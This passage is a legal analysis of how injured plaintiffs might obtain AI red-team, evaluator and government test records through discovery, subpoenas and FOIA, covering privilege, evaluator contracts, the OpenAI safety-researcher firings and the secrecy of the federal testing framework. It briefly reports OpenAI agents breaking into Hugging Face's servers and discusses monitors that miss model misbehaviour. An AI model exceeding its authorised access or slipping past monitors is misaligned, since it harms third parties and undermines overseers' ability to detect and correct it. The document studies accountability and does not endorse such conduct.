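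English law is closer to the Virginia test. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had written it both to prevent further accidents and to prepare for her claim. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

The facts in the report are not privileged, even if the report itself is. The US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The injured user's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether the safeguards failed in long conversations and when the engineer learned of it. The engineer cannot refuse to answer merely because the same information went to counsel.

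Unlike a hacked company's logs, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the breach, a red team's transcripts exist only because somebody ran the test. If a judge protects the transcripts from disclosure, the plaintiff has to rely on an engineer's memory or test the model again and hope to find the same flaw. Finding it again may prove that the flaw existed, but not that the developer knew about it.

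### What sharing gives up

A developer can lose protection by showing the report to others, which lawyers call waiver. Attorney-client privilege depends on secrecy, so disclosure to almost any outsider can end it. Work-product protection is meant to keep material from an opponent, so it usually survives unless the developer gives the report to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one.

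| Who receives the report | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant helping the developer's lawyers give advice | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Independent evaluator that keeps it confidential | Probably lost | Probably kept |
| Independent evaluator free to publish it | Lost | At serious risk |
| Government tester | Usually lost | Courts disagree |
| The public | Lost for what the developer published | Lost for what the developer published |

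California is strict about waiver when a company shares a privileged report with the government. In *McKesson HBOC, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2004), a state appeals court held that a company had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection by giving federal investigators its lawyers' report on accounting problems, even though the investigators had agreed to keep it confidential. Shareholders could therefore obtain the report too. A 2022 federal law lets companies that run critical infrastructure report certain cyberattacks to the federal government without waiving privilege, but it does not cover a voluntary report on how a new model behaves.

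Publishing part of a privileged report does not necessarily waive privilege for the rest. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz wrote a book about defending Claus von Bülow against charges of trying to murder his wife. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a federal appeals court held that publishing the book waived privilege only for the conversations it disclosed. By the same reasoning, a developer that summarises a privileged test report in a system card would lose privilege for the summary but might keep it for the rest of the report.

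That changes if the developer relies on the test in court. In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court explained that an employer can't defend itself by pointing to a lawyer's investigation and then refuse to let the other side examine it. Likewise, a developer that wants to tell a jury how thoroughly it tested a model would have to let the other side examine the test report. Since careful testing is one of the best defenses to a negligence claim, withholding the report may hurt the developer more than disclosing it.

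### A privilege for candid self-criticism

Some defendants have asked for a privilege that would protect honest internal criticism even when no lawyer was involved. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case over a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the patient's care. A federal judge in Washington refused to order their release without a showing of exceptional need, because doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their comments could be used in a lawsuit.

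A cruise company tried the same argument in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). An injured crew member wanted the minutes of the ship's safety committee from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered the company to produce them. It held that the privilege would not cover routine safety reviews before an accident, and left open whether the privilege exists at all. The judges thought companies would keep holding such reviews without the privilege, mainly because finding hazards early helps them avoid lawsuits.

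AI testing before release looks much more like the safety committee than the hospital meeting, so a developer in California is unlikely to succeed with this argument in federal court. It is even less likely to succeed in the state's own courts, which recognise only the privileges in statutes and constitutions. But the Ninth Circuit was guessing about how companies behave, and interviews with cybersecurity lawyers and investigators give some evidence on whether it guessed correctly.

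### What lawyers told investigators not to write

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, for 30 to 60 minutes each. According to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), these were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others. The researchers classified 23 lawyers' answers to 24 questions, although they had not given the lawyers a questionnaire. They also reviewed 24 insurers' published lists of approved firms and found four law firms held 38% of the places for lawyers.

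None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups."

When lawyers allowed a report, they often objected to including recommendations. One explained that if an expert lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on one of the other six. The same lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to state that a particular server was vulnerable.

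Many lawyers thought they could pass on the advice orally. Investigators were less confident, and one pointed out that nobody would read 7,000 IP addresses aloud. Others said that without a written report, IT managers lost a document they could have used to ask for money. The researchers did not measure whether companies with no written report suffered more breaches later.

The results for tests done before a breach are the most relevant to AI, and they are milder. Most lawyers doubted that privilege would cover these tests, but most people who discussed the problem thought that companies gained far more from testing than they risked in court. This supports the Ninth Circuit's guess. A few lawyers, however, worried that some clients would avoid a candid assessment.

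Some lawyers also removed bright red warnings and "unrealistic deadlines" from test reports, sometimes with good reason, because security firms exaggerate problems to sell more work. But one lawyer, after a terrible result from a penetration test (a simulated break-in), told the testers to leave the report as a draft. Another said that particularly negative assessments never reached the client. A developer whose lawyer did that would have paid for a deep test without learning its most important result.

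Investigators also faced some pressure to investigate breaches less thoroughly. Law firms on insurers' lists sent them so much work that they were wary of proposing tests the lawyers had not requested. One lawyer praised companies that work quickly and "don't turn over every single rock."

Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview in-house general counsel, who may advise against a test before any outside lawyer hears of it. So the evidence that privilege worries have little effect on testing is weaker than the evidence that they reduce written reports. The researchers found many participants through unsolicited emails and recommendations, and Woods and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track how many people they invited. The lawyers interviewed also had an interest in describing their own influence as harmless.

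The interviews mostly concern American practice and ended before ChatGPT appeared. Woods told The Stack that the more extreme approach was much less common in the UK, where litigation over breaches matters less.

Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a new privilege for work done after a breach. Companies would keep the privilege even if they shared the results, but in exchange they would have to disclose specified technical evidence. The authors would not protect tests done before a breach, because they found little sign that fear of disclosure was stopping companies from running them and did not want to deprive plaintiffs of the results.

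### Advice on AI red-teaming

After the Capital One ruling, a commentary in National Law Review urged companies to have lawyers direct their vulnerability scans and penetration tests, and not to share the results with outsiders the lawyers had not hired. Since 2024, law firms have taken a similar approach to AI. DLA Piper, for example, offers "legal red teaming", in which lawyers and technical staff attack a client's model to look for legal risks.

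Privilege is most plausible when the lawyer needs the result to answer a legal question. A company might ask its lawyer whether a hiring tool breaks discrimination law, and the lawyer might hire a statistician to test the tool. This resembles the Arby's case. A test of whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon is different, because a responsible developer would run it before release even if nobody could sue. A law firm probably can't guarantee that such a test will stay out of court.

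This kind of advice encourages developers to test, but through lawyers. It is weak evidence of what lawyers say in private, since a firm that sells testing has no reason to publicly discourage it. What Meta's researchers wrote about their lawyers shows that private advice can be quite different.

The cybersecurity evidence suggests that lawyers discourage writing up and sharing findings much more than they discourage testing. In AI, independent testing could suffer most. METR publishes its own conclusions, so it can't easily act as a law firm's confidential consultant. A developer that followed the privilege advice closely would prefer a contractor who reported only to the developer's lawyers. The developer might run just as many tests, but outsiders would learn less from them, and its own engineers might too.

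A developer can get confidential legal advice without going that far. The Premera judge noted that if a lawyer uses the facts in an ordinary audit to write a separate document for litigation, that document can be protected. An AI developer could let testers write a full technical report for its engineers and ask its lawyers for a separate memo on the legal risks. A plaintiff could probably obtain the technical report, but on the reasoning in these cases, sending it through a law firm would probably not have protected it either.

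## Agreements between AI developers and their evaluators

An evaluator that deals with a developer directly, rather than through the developer's law firm, usually signs a contract about what it may see and publish. The contract can keep a finding from the public but not from a court, though some of its terms affect what an injured person will find by suing.

### METR and GPT-5

METR tested its earliest models, GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

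OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In its report on the model, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. None of METR's other reports at the time had needed that approval.

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist" (statements about the model it had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a report that nobody intended as formal oversight.

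The interim report would interest a lawyer most because it gave OpenAI METR's findings in writing six days before GPT-5 launched on 7 August. METR's conclusions were reassuring, so the timing helps OpenAI more than a plaintiff. If the findings had been worse, the report would have been proof that OpenAI knew about them before it released the model.

METR has seldom tested a model without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR did 12 of them, including all those about American models, in partnership with the developer. The other three concern Chinese models. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free access and tokens (credit for running their models).

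### METR inside Anthropic

A METR team now has employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work there on company equipment and that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

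A developer's right to redact can be broad. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

That review was part of a larger assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

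METR still published its disagreement with Anthropic. It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove supporting evidence but not the disagreement, which anyone suing over one of those models can now quote without a court order.

### OpenAI's four pilots

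Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The agreements OpenAI announced in November fall short of that. The pilot "appears much more restrictive" than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

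Transluce will work with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. It will also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts and the company's written safety arguments. It can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

METR's planned search of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could produce the most damaging evidence. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If METR found any, OpenAI would know of both a hazard and a gap in its testing. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so a plaintiff is more likely to find its work in the company's files than published online.

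The main published terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the developer may do to the report | What the evaluator may say about it | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Approve the whole text | METR listed the redactions publicly | Confidentiality agreement |
| METR's risk review at Anthropic, 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | None stated in METR's redaction summary |
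| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to use what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results on internal-only models |

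The full contracts are not public. Transluce's summary is unusually detailed, but it does not cover who owns the assessors' notes, how long anyone keeps them, whether OpenAI withholds legally privileged documents, or what happens if a court demands the records.

OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure Transluce uses, so when the assessors leave, most of their notes will probably still be on OpenAI's systems. A plaintiff should therefore ask OpenAI for them first. A company must preserve documents related to a lawsuit it faces or expects, so OpenAI could not safely wipe those devices if they held anything relevant to the ChatGPT cases.

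Giving these evaluators broad access also puts legal privilege at risk, because they are free to publish. A careful lawyer would withhold the company's legal advice from them, and would have a legitimate reason to.

### How the terms affect a plaintiff

When a developer redacts a passage from the public report, it and usually the evaluator still have the original. If the evaluator states that something important is missing, a plaintiff's lawyer knows what to ask for. The lawyer learns much less if the passage is removed without any notice. Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is therefore more useful in litigation than it may look.

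Apollo's attestation rule could also create evidence. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A plaintiff could use a formal confirmation against OpenAI as the company's own statement. The engineer's remark might not be enough in a California court, because the rule on statements by a company's staff generally covers only people with authority to speak for it. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to be careful about what the company attests to. Apollo could report a refusal to confirm, though the refusal would prove little.

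Delaying publication can also be awkward for a developer, because it then knows about a problem before its users do. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Security researchers have long worked this way, and Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days. Suppose a tester reports a failing safeguard on 1 March and publishes on 1 June, and the failure injures a user on 1 May. By the time of the injury, the developer has had two months' notice of a failure that the user hasn't been told about.

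The developer would argue that early publication teaches attackers what to do. That argument is good for a jailbreak but poor if the model responds badly to suicidal users, because they and their families could have used the warning.

Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could matter for punitive damages in California because directors would receive the findings. However, they are directors of the Foundation, and OpenAI could argue that they don't manage the business that released the model. The plaintiff would also have to prove that someone senior approved the conduct, not just received a report.

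Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the largest gap. A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an assessor had warned OpenAI about such a model under these terms, the victim could learn of the warning only through discovery or a leak.

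### Subpoenas to private evaluators

A confidentiality agreement does not excuse an evaluator from complying with a subpoena (a demand for documents or testimony that a court will enforce), because private organisations can't agree to withhold evidence from a court. The agreement usually requires the evaluator to tell the developer about the demand, so that the developer can object.

The developer would then normally ask for a *protective order*, in which the judge limits who may see the documents and how they may use them. For example, the judge might let only the plaintiff's lawyers and experts read about training methods, and forbid them from using the information outside the case. The plaintiff can still use the finding to prove the claim.

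Documents become harder to keep secret as the case approaches a decision. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" for sealing documents filed with a motion about the merits of a case. Protecting a trade secret can qualify. The risk of embarrassment is not enough by itself, and neither is the risk of more lawsuits, which a liability lawyer would care about most.

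Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives evaluators some protection from subpoenas. A judge may cancel or narrow a subpoena that asks for confidential research. The judge may also do so when a subpoena asks for the opinions of an expert whom neither side hired, if those opinions come from a study that no party requested and do not describe the events in dispute. METR's reports on DeepSeek's models fit this second category well, but its studies in partnership with OpenAI fit it badly, because a plaintiff suing OpenAI would argue that OpenAI requested them. The judge can still order the expert to comply if the plaintiff has a substantial need and will pay reasonable compensation.

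Courts often decide these disputes by how badly the party needs the material. In *Deitchman v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1984), the drug maker Squibb was defending a claim over DES, a hormone that doctors had given to pregnant women and that researchers had linked to cancer in their daughters. Squibb subpoenaed records from a cancer registry run by Arthur Herbst, a doctor at the University of Chicago who had promised confidentiality. The trial judge cancelled the subpoena. A federal appeals court reversed that decision because Squibb could not properly challenge conclusions drawn from the registry without seeing the data. It told the judge to find a way to protect the patients.

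In *Cusumano v. Microsoft Corp.* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to give Microsoft the tapes and notes of two business professors who had interviewed employees of its rival Netscape for a book, under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft wanted the material to defend itself in an antitrust case. The court worried that disclosure would make people stop talking to researchers, and it noted that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees directly.

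METR's notes from its interviews at Anthropic resemble the professors' tapes, so a judge might well tell a plaintiff to question Anthropic's employees instead. The raw transcripts of a test are closer to Herbst's registry. A plaintiff would especially need them if the developer had withdrawn the model.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its measures against leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models code names such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model wrote. It does not mention subpoenas or how long it keeps records when describing these measures. The confidentiality labels may make subpoenaed records easier to find.

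Answering a subpoena for documents could take a small nonprofit weeks. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans Inc.* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that when a judge orders an organization outside the lawsuit to comply with a subpoena over its objection, the party seeking the documents must cover that organization's significant costs. The court considered $20,000 significant. This rule helps evaluators such as METR in federal court, but it does not make up for researchers' lost time.

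A plaintiff in an American case who wants an evaluator's records held in Britain would usually have to ask an English court for help. English courts will order a third party to produce particular documents for a foreign trial, but not everything it has on a subject. This could affect Apollo Research, which began in London.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The contracts assume that a developer's employees will speak to evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about what one of them had told METR.

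OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported on 1 October that the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

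The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that all three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

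The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told METR more than OpenAI allowed. OpenAI has not said publicly which messages broke which rule, so outsiders can't tell whether he did.

Neither side has said that OpenAI was worried about being sued. The worry would have been reasonable, since an employee's message to METR about the break-in could show what OpenAI's staff knew and when. But a company protecting trade secrets or security details might have acted the same way. The dismissals are therefore good evidence that employees can take a personal risk by talking to an evaluator, though they show little about what the lawyers thought.

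The dismissals could still reduce what future plaintiffs find. The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They no longer work there and can't observe this directly, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. If they are right, OpenAI's employees will put less in writing to evaluators. The attestation rule that Apollo accepted about six weeks later also gives OpenAI more control over what employees' conversations lead to, though OpenAI may have had that rule in mind long before the dismissals.

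### Whether fear of lawsuits limits the testing

Direct testimony on this question is scarce because company lawyers, who would know best, would usually breach a professional duty by publicly describing such advice. In Meta's case, researchers wrote the advice down and a judge ordered the company to hand over the documents. No similar evidence has come out of an AI developer.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after advising it on preparing for advanced AI, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles that he could not publish on all the topics important to him. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Both accounts of the restrictions are credible because they come from people who worked under them,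 but neither Brundage nor the letter's signatories gave lawsuits by injured people as the reason for the restrictions.

Evaluators know what a developer redacted, but they may not know why. Sato can credibly say that the GPT-5 redactions did not change METR's conclusions, but he can't say what OpenAI's lawyers discussed among themselves. METR also depends on developers for access, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism of them.

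The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closest to naming the problem when it warns that sharing safety information quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The warning is general and doesn't report that any company held something back. The forum's member companies would also benefit from legal protection, so it has a reason to stress the danger. METR has acknowledged that making developers disclose risks could encourage them not to look for any, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary. This is a prediction about incentives, but it runs against the interest of METR, which would like to see more disclosure.

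Evaluators use lawyers too, so the presence of lawyers in a negotiation proves little. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate its agreements with the four companies in its 2026 risk assessment, and METR got access to non-public information and produced a public report of more than 300 pages.

Other motives explain many of the restrictions at least as well. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evidence it redacted from METR's assessment concerned the speed of its research. Rivals would want that evidence, while a person injured by Claude would seldom need it, so trade secrecy better explains that redaction.

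Security is a good reason for OpenAI to provide the devices and to screen Transluce's staff. Evaluations also take staff time. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Anthropic's employees had to give interviews and explain the data. A company that dislikes bad publicity will also want to soften a report, whether or not anyone is likely to sue, because press coverage comes years before a trial.

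A lawyer worried about liability at trial would probably redact dates, names and warnings, rather than the figures and methods that someone protecting trade secrets would remove. The extracts from GPT-5's reasoning look like trade secrets, since a competitor could learn from them how OpenAI trains its models. The missing context about the interim report is something a lawyer would notice, because it concerns what OpenAI had been told just before a launch. But it is a single item from a favourable report. A plaintiff who obtained the private and public versions of several reports could make a proper comparison, much as Judge Kang let the plaintiffs compare Meta's drafts.

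## Requests for government testers' records

In the United States, an injured person who wants a government tester's records without suing would use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The main dispute so far over the government's AI testing suggests that she would receive little, since officials found 60 relevant pages in October 2026 and withheld all of them.

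### A request for the rules

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that works to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian. On 7 August 2026, it asked four federal agencies about the framework President Trump ordered in June for reviewing AI models before release. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government sole access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days, after which selected "trusted partners" can have early access.

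Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the text of the framework, the companies involved in it and its legal basis. The other three cover the terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate on software vulnerabilities.

None of the six categories covers test results. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit on 1 September, disclaims any interest in the classified benchmarks used to decide which models need review. The group also did not send the request to NIST, whose centre tests the models. The case is therefore evidence of how secretive the administration is about testing in general, but a ruling would not decide whether the public can see a particular model's results.

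An injured person's lawyer could still cite the framework's rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, if they call for developers to fix certain flaws before release. The rules might also show when the government normally gives a developer its findings, which would help establish when the developer learned of a flaw.

The White House planned to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy compared this with private testers' conduct. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published a separate analysis based on about 1,300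 agent transcripts.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the first records in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the 132 pages were almost entirely redacted. The two sides then told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

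On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. It withheld 30 records in full and said it could not separate out any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The office did supply a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it:

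| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index contains nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to decide whether the agencies searched properly for them.

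### The four exemptions

*Exemption 1* covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. The October letter warned that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." That warning is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, but the exemption could still apply. The executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and considers that document individually. Protect Democracy can ask who classified the framework and when, but judges usually defer to the government on whether disclosure would harm national security.

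*Exemption 3* covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that tell the government about cyber threats and defences against them. A description of an unrepaired software flaw would fit that law well, but rules that officials wrote or a list of approved customers fit it much less well. Congress had set the law to expire on 30 September 2026, but it continues to protect information that companies shared before any expiry, and all 30 records predate that date.

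*Exemption 4* covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The government says the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, so this claim is fairly strong. Protect Democracy's best answer may be *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), which binds the trial judge. In that case, the appeals court held that the government could not treat the names of companies supplying an execution drug as commercial merely because publicity might hurt their business. The question would be whether the messages reveal OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers, or the government's own decision about who may use a powerful model.

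*Exemption 5* covers internal government documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government cites the privileges for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. These fit the draft executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but they fit the framework badly because officials had finished it and gone over it with companies. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that the White House had circulated widely within the government. The framework's secrecy therefore depends mostly on whether a court upholds its classification.

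Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November.

### The American centre stops publishing

Until mid-2026, a plaintiff could read some of the centre's findings online, such as its research on security vulnerabilities in Chinese models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's order.

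Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the two White House officials responsible and urged them to let the centre publish. The letter, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), responds to press reports, so it does not independently confirm the instruction. An Associated Press story in November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), provided better confirmation that the centre had stopped publishing its research, because it did not attribute this to anonymous sources. The halt is well established, but the claim that officials ordered it still rests on unnamed sources.

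The same story, citing two former officials, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could affect FOIA requests, because the US Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) that the law does not cover the president's immediate personal staff or units whose only function is to advise him. FOIA still covers test logs on NIST's computers, regardless of whom the staff report to. It would probably not cover a finding delivered orally to a presidential adviser if the adviser made the only note of it.

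### Asking for one model's results

Suppose the American centre tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026, a month before its launch. The stroke patient from the invented hospital case asks NIST for the final report, the logs and every message the centre sent to OpenAI about the results. She doesn't have to explain why she wants them, and her injury gives her no stronger claim to them than a journalist would have.

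NIST would have 20 working days to respond, although agencies often take far longer. It would normally notify OpenAI before releasing any records, so the company could object to the release of anything confidential. If NIST decided to release the records anyway, OpenAI could sue to stop it. The patient might therefore wait months for the company and the government to resolve their dispute.

OpenAI would rely on Exemption 4. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through food stamps. Lower courts had been asking whether disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The US Supreme Court rejected that test as an addition to the words of the law. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when two conditions are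 met:

1. The owner customarily and actually keeps the information private.
2. The owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The court did not decide whether the second condition is always necessary. A developer that gave the centre technical notes under a confidentiality clause would meet both conditions. The public's interest in safety does not weigh against withholding the notes, because Exemption 4 has no public-interest test. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold records, but a federal appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that harm to the company's commercial interests is enough.

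The exemption protects only information "obtained from a person" outside the federal government, and NIST did not obtain its own scores from OpenAI. In *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), the publisher of a consumer magazine wanted the agency's hearing aid test results, and a federal judge in New York held that Exemption 4 did not cover results the government had produced itself. OpenAI could reply that the logs are full of information obtained from the company, because the model's answers came from its servers. That argument is stronger for the transcripts than for a finding such as "the model broke into the network in 12 of 12 attempts".

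### Cooperative research agreements

Congress has partly closed this gap for one type of arrangement. In a *cooperative research and development agreement*, a federal laboratory and an outside party pool staff, equipment or other resources for a specified research project. The laboratory may receive money from its partner but may not pay the partner. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, the government must not disclose the partner's confidential commercial information. The laboratory may also protect from disclosure, for up to five years, any results of the joint work that would have been confidential if the partner had supplied them.

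This second protection would cover the scores that Exemption 4 probably does not. If NIST protected results from October 2026 for the full period, they could stay secret until October 2031, though the protection is optional and NIST could release them sooner. Under California law, the patient, injured in spring 2027, would normally have to sue by spring 2029.

It is unclear whether the developers' testing agreements are of this type. In 2024 NIST described those with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology. In May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has used the formal type before, when it required members of its separate AI safety consortium to sign one.

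An agreement's title may not be decisive, because the statute defines these agreements by what each side contributes. An arrangement in which a developer provides free access to a model and NIST provides the testers arguably fits that definition. But a laboratory that wanted the five-year protection would usually say so in the contract. The patient should therefore request the agreement along with the results. If NIST claims the protection, she can ask it to identify the provision that makes the test a cooperative research project.

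For her request, the likely outcomes are:

| Record | Main obstacle | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical notes about the model | Exemption 4 | Withheld |
| The centre's logs and scores | Exemption 1 if classified; section 3710a if the agreement qualifies | Uncertain |
| The centre's messages to OpenAI about its findings | The same two obstacles | Findings uncertain; dates may come out |
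| Drafts and internal advice | Exemption 5 | Mostly withheld |
| Results that the centre or OpenAI has already published | None | Released |

Classification is the hardest obstacle to getting records of cyber and biological tests. Trump's order calls for a classified process to set the threshold at which a model needs review, so NIST may be unable to release a score without revealing something about that threshold. This secrecy has no five-year limit.

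Agencies must release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and even a heavily redacted message could be useful. For example, an email from the centre to OpenAI on 20 October 2026 with the subject line "safeguard failures" and its body redacted would prove that OpenAI had received some warning before the launch. Her lawyer could put the date in the complaint and ask OpenAI for the missing text.

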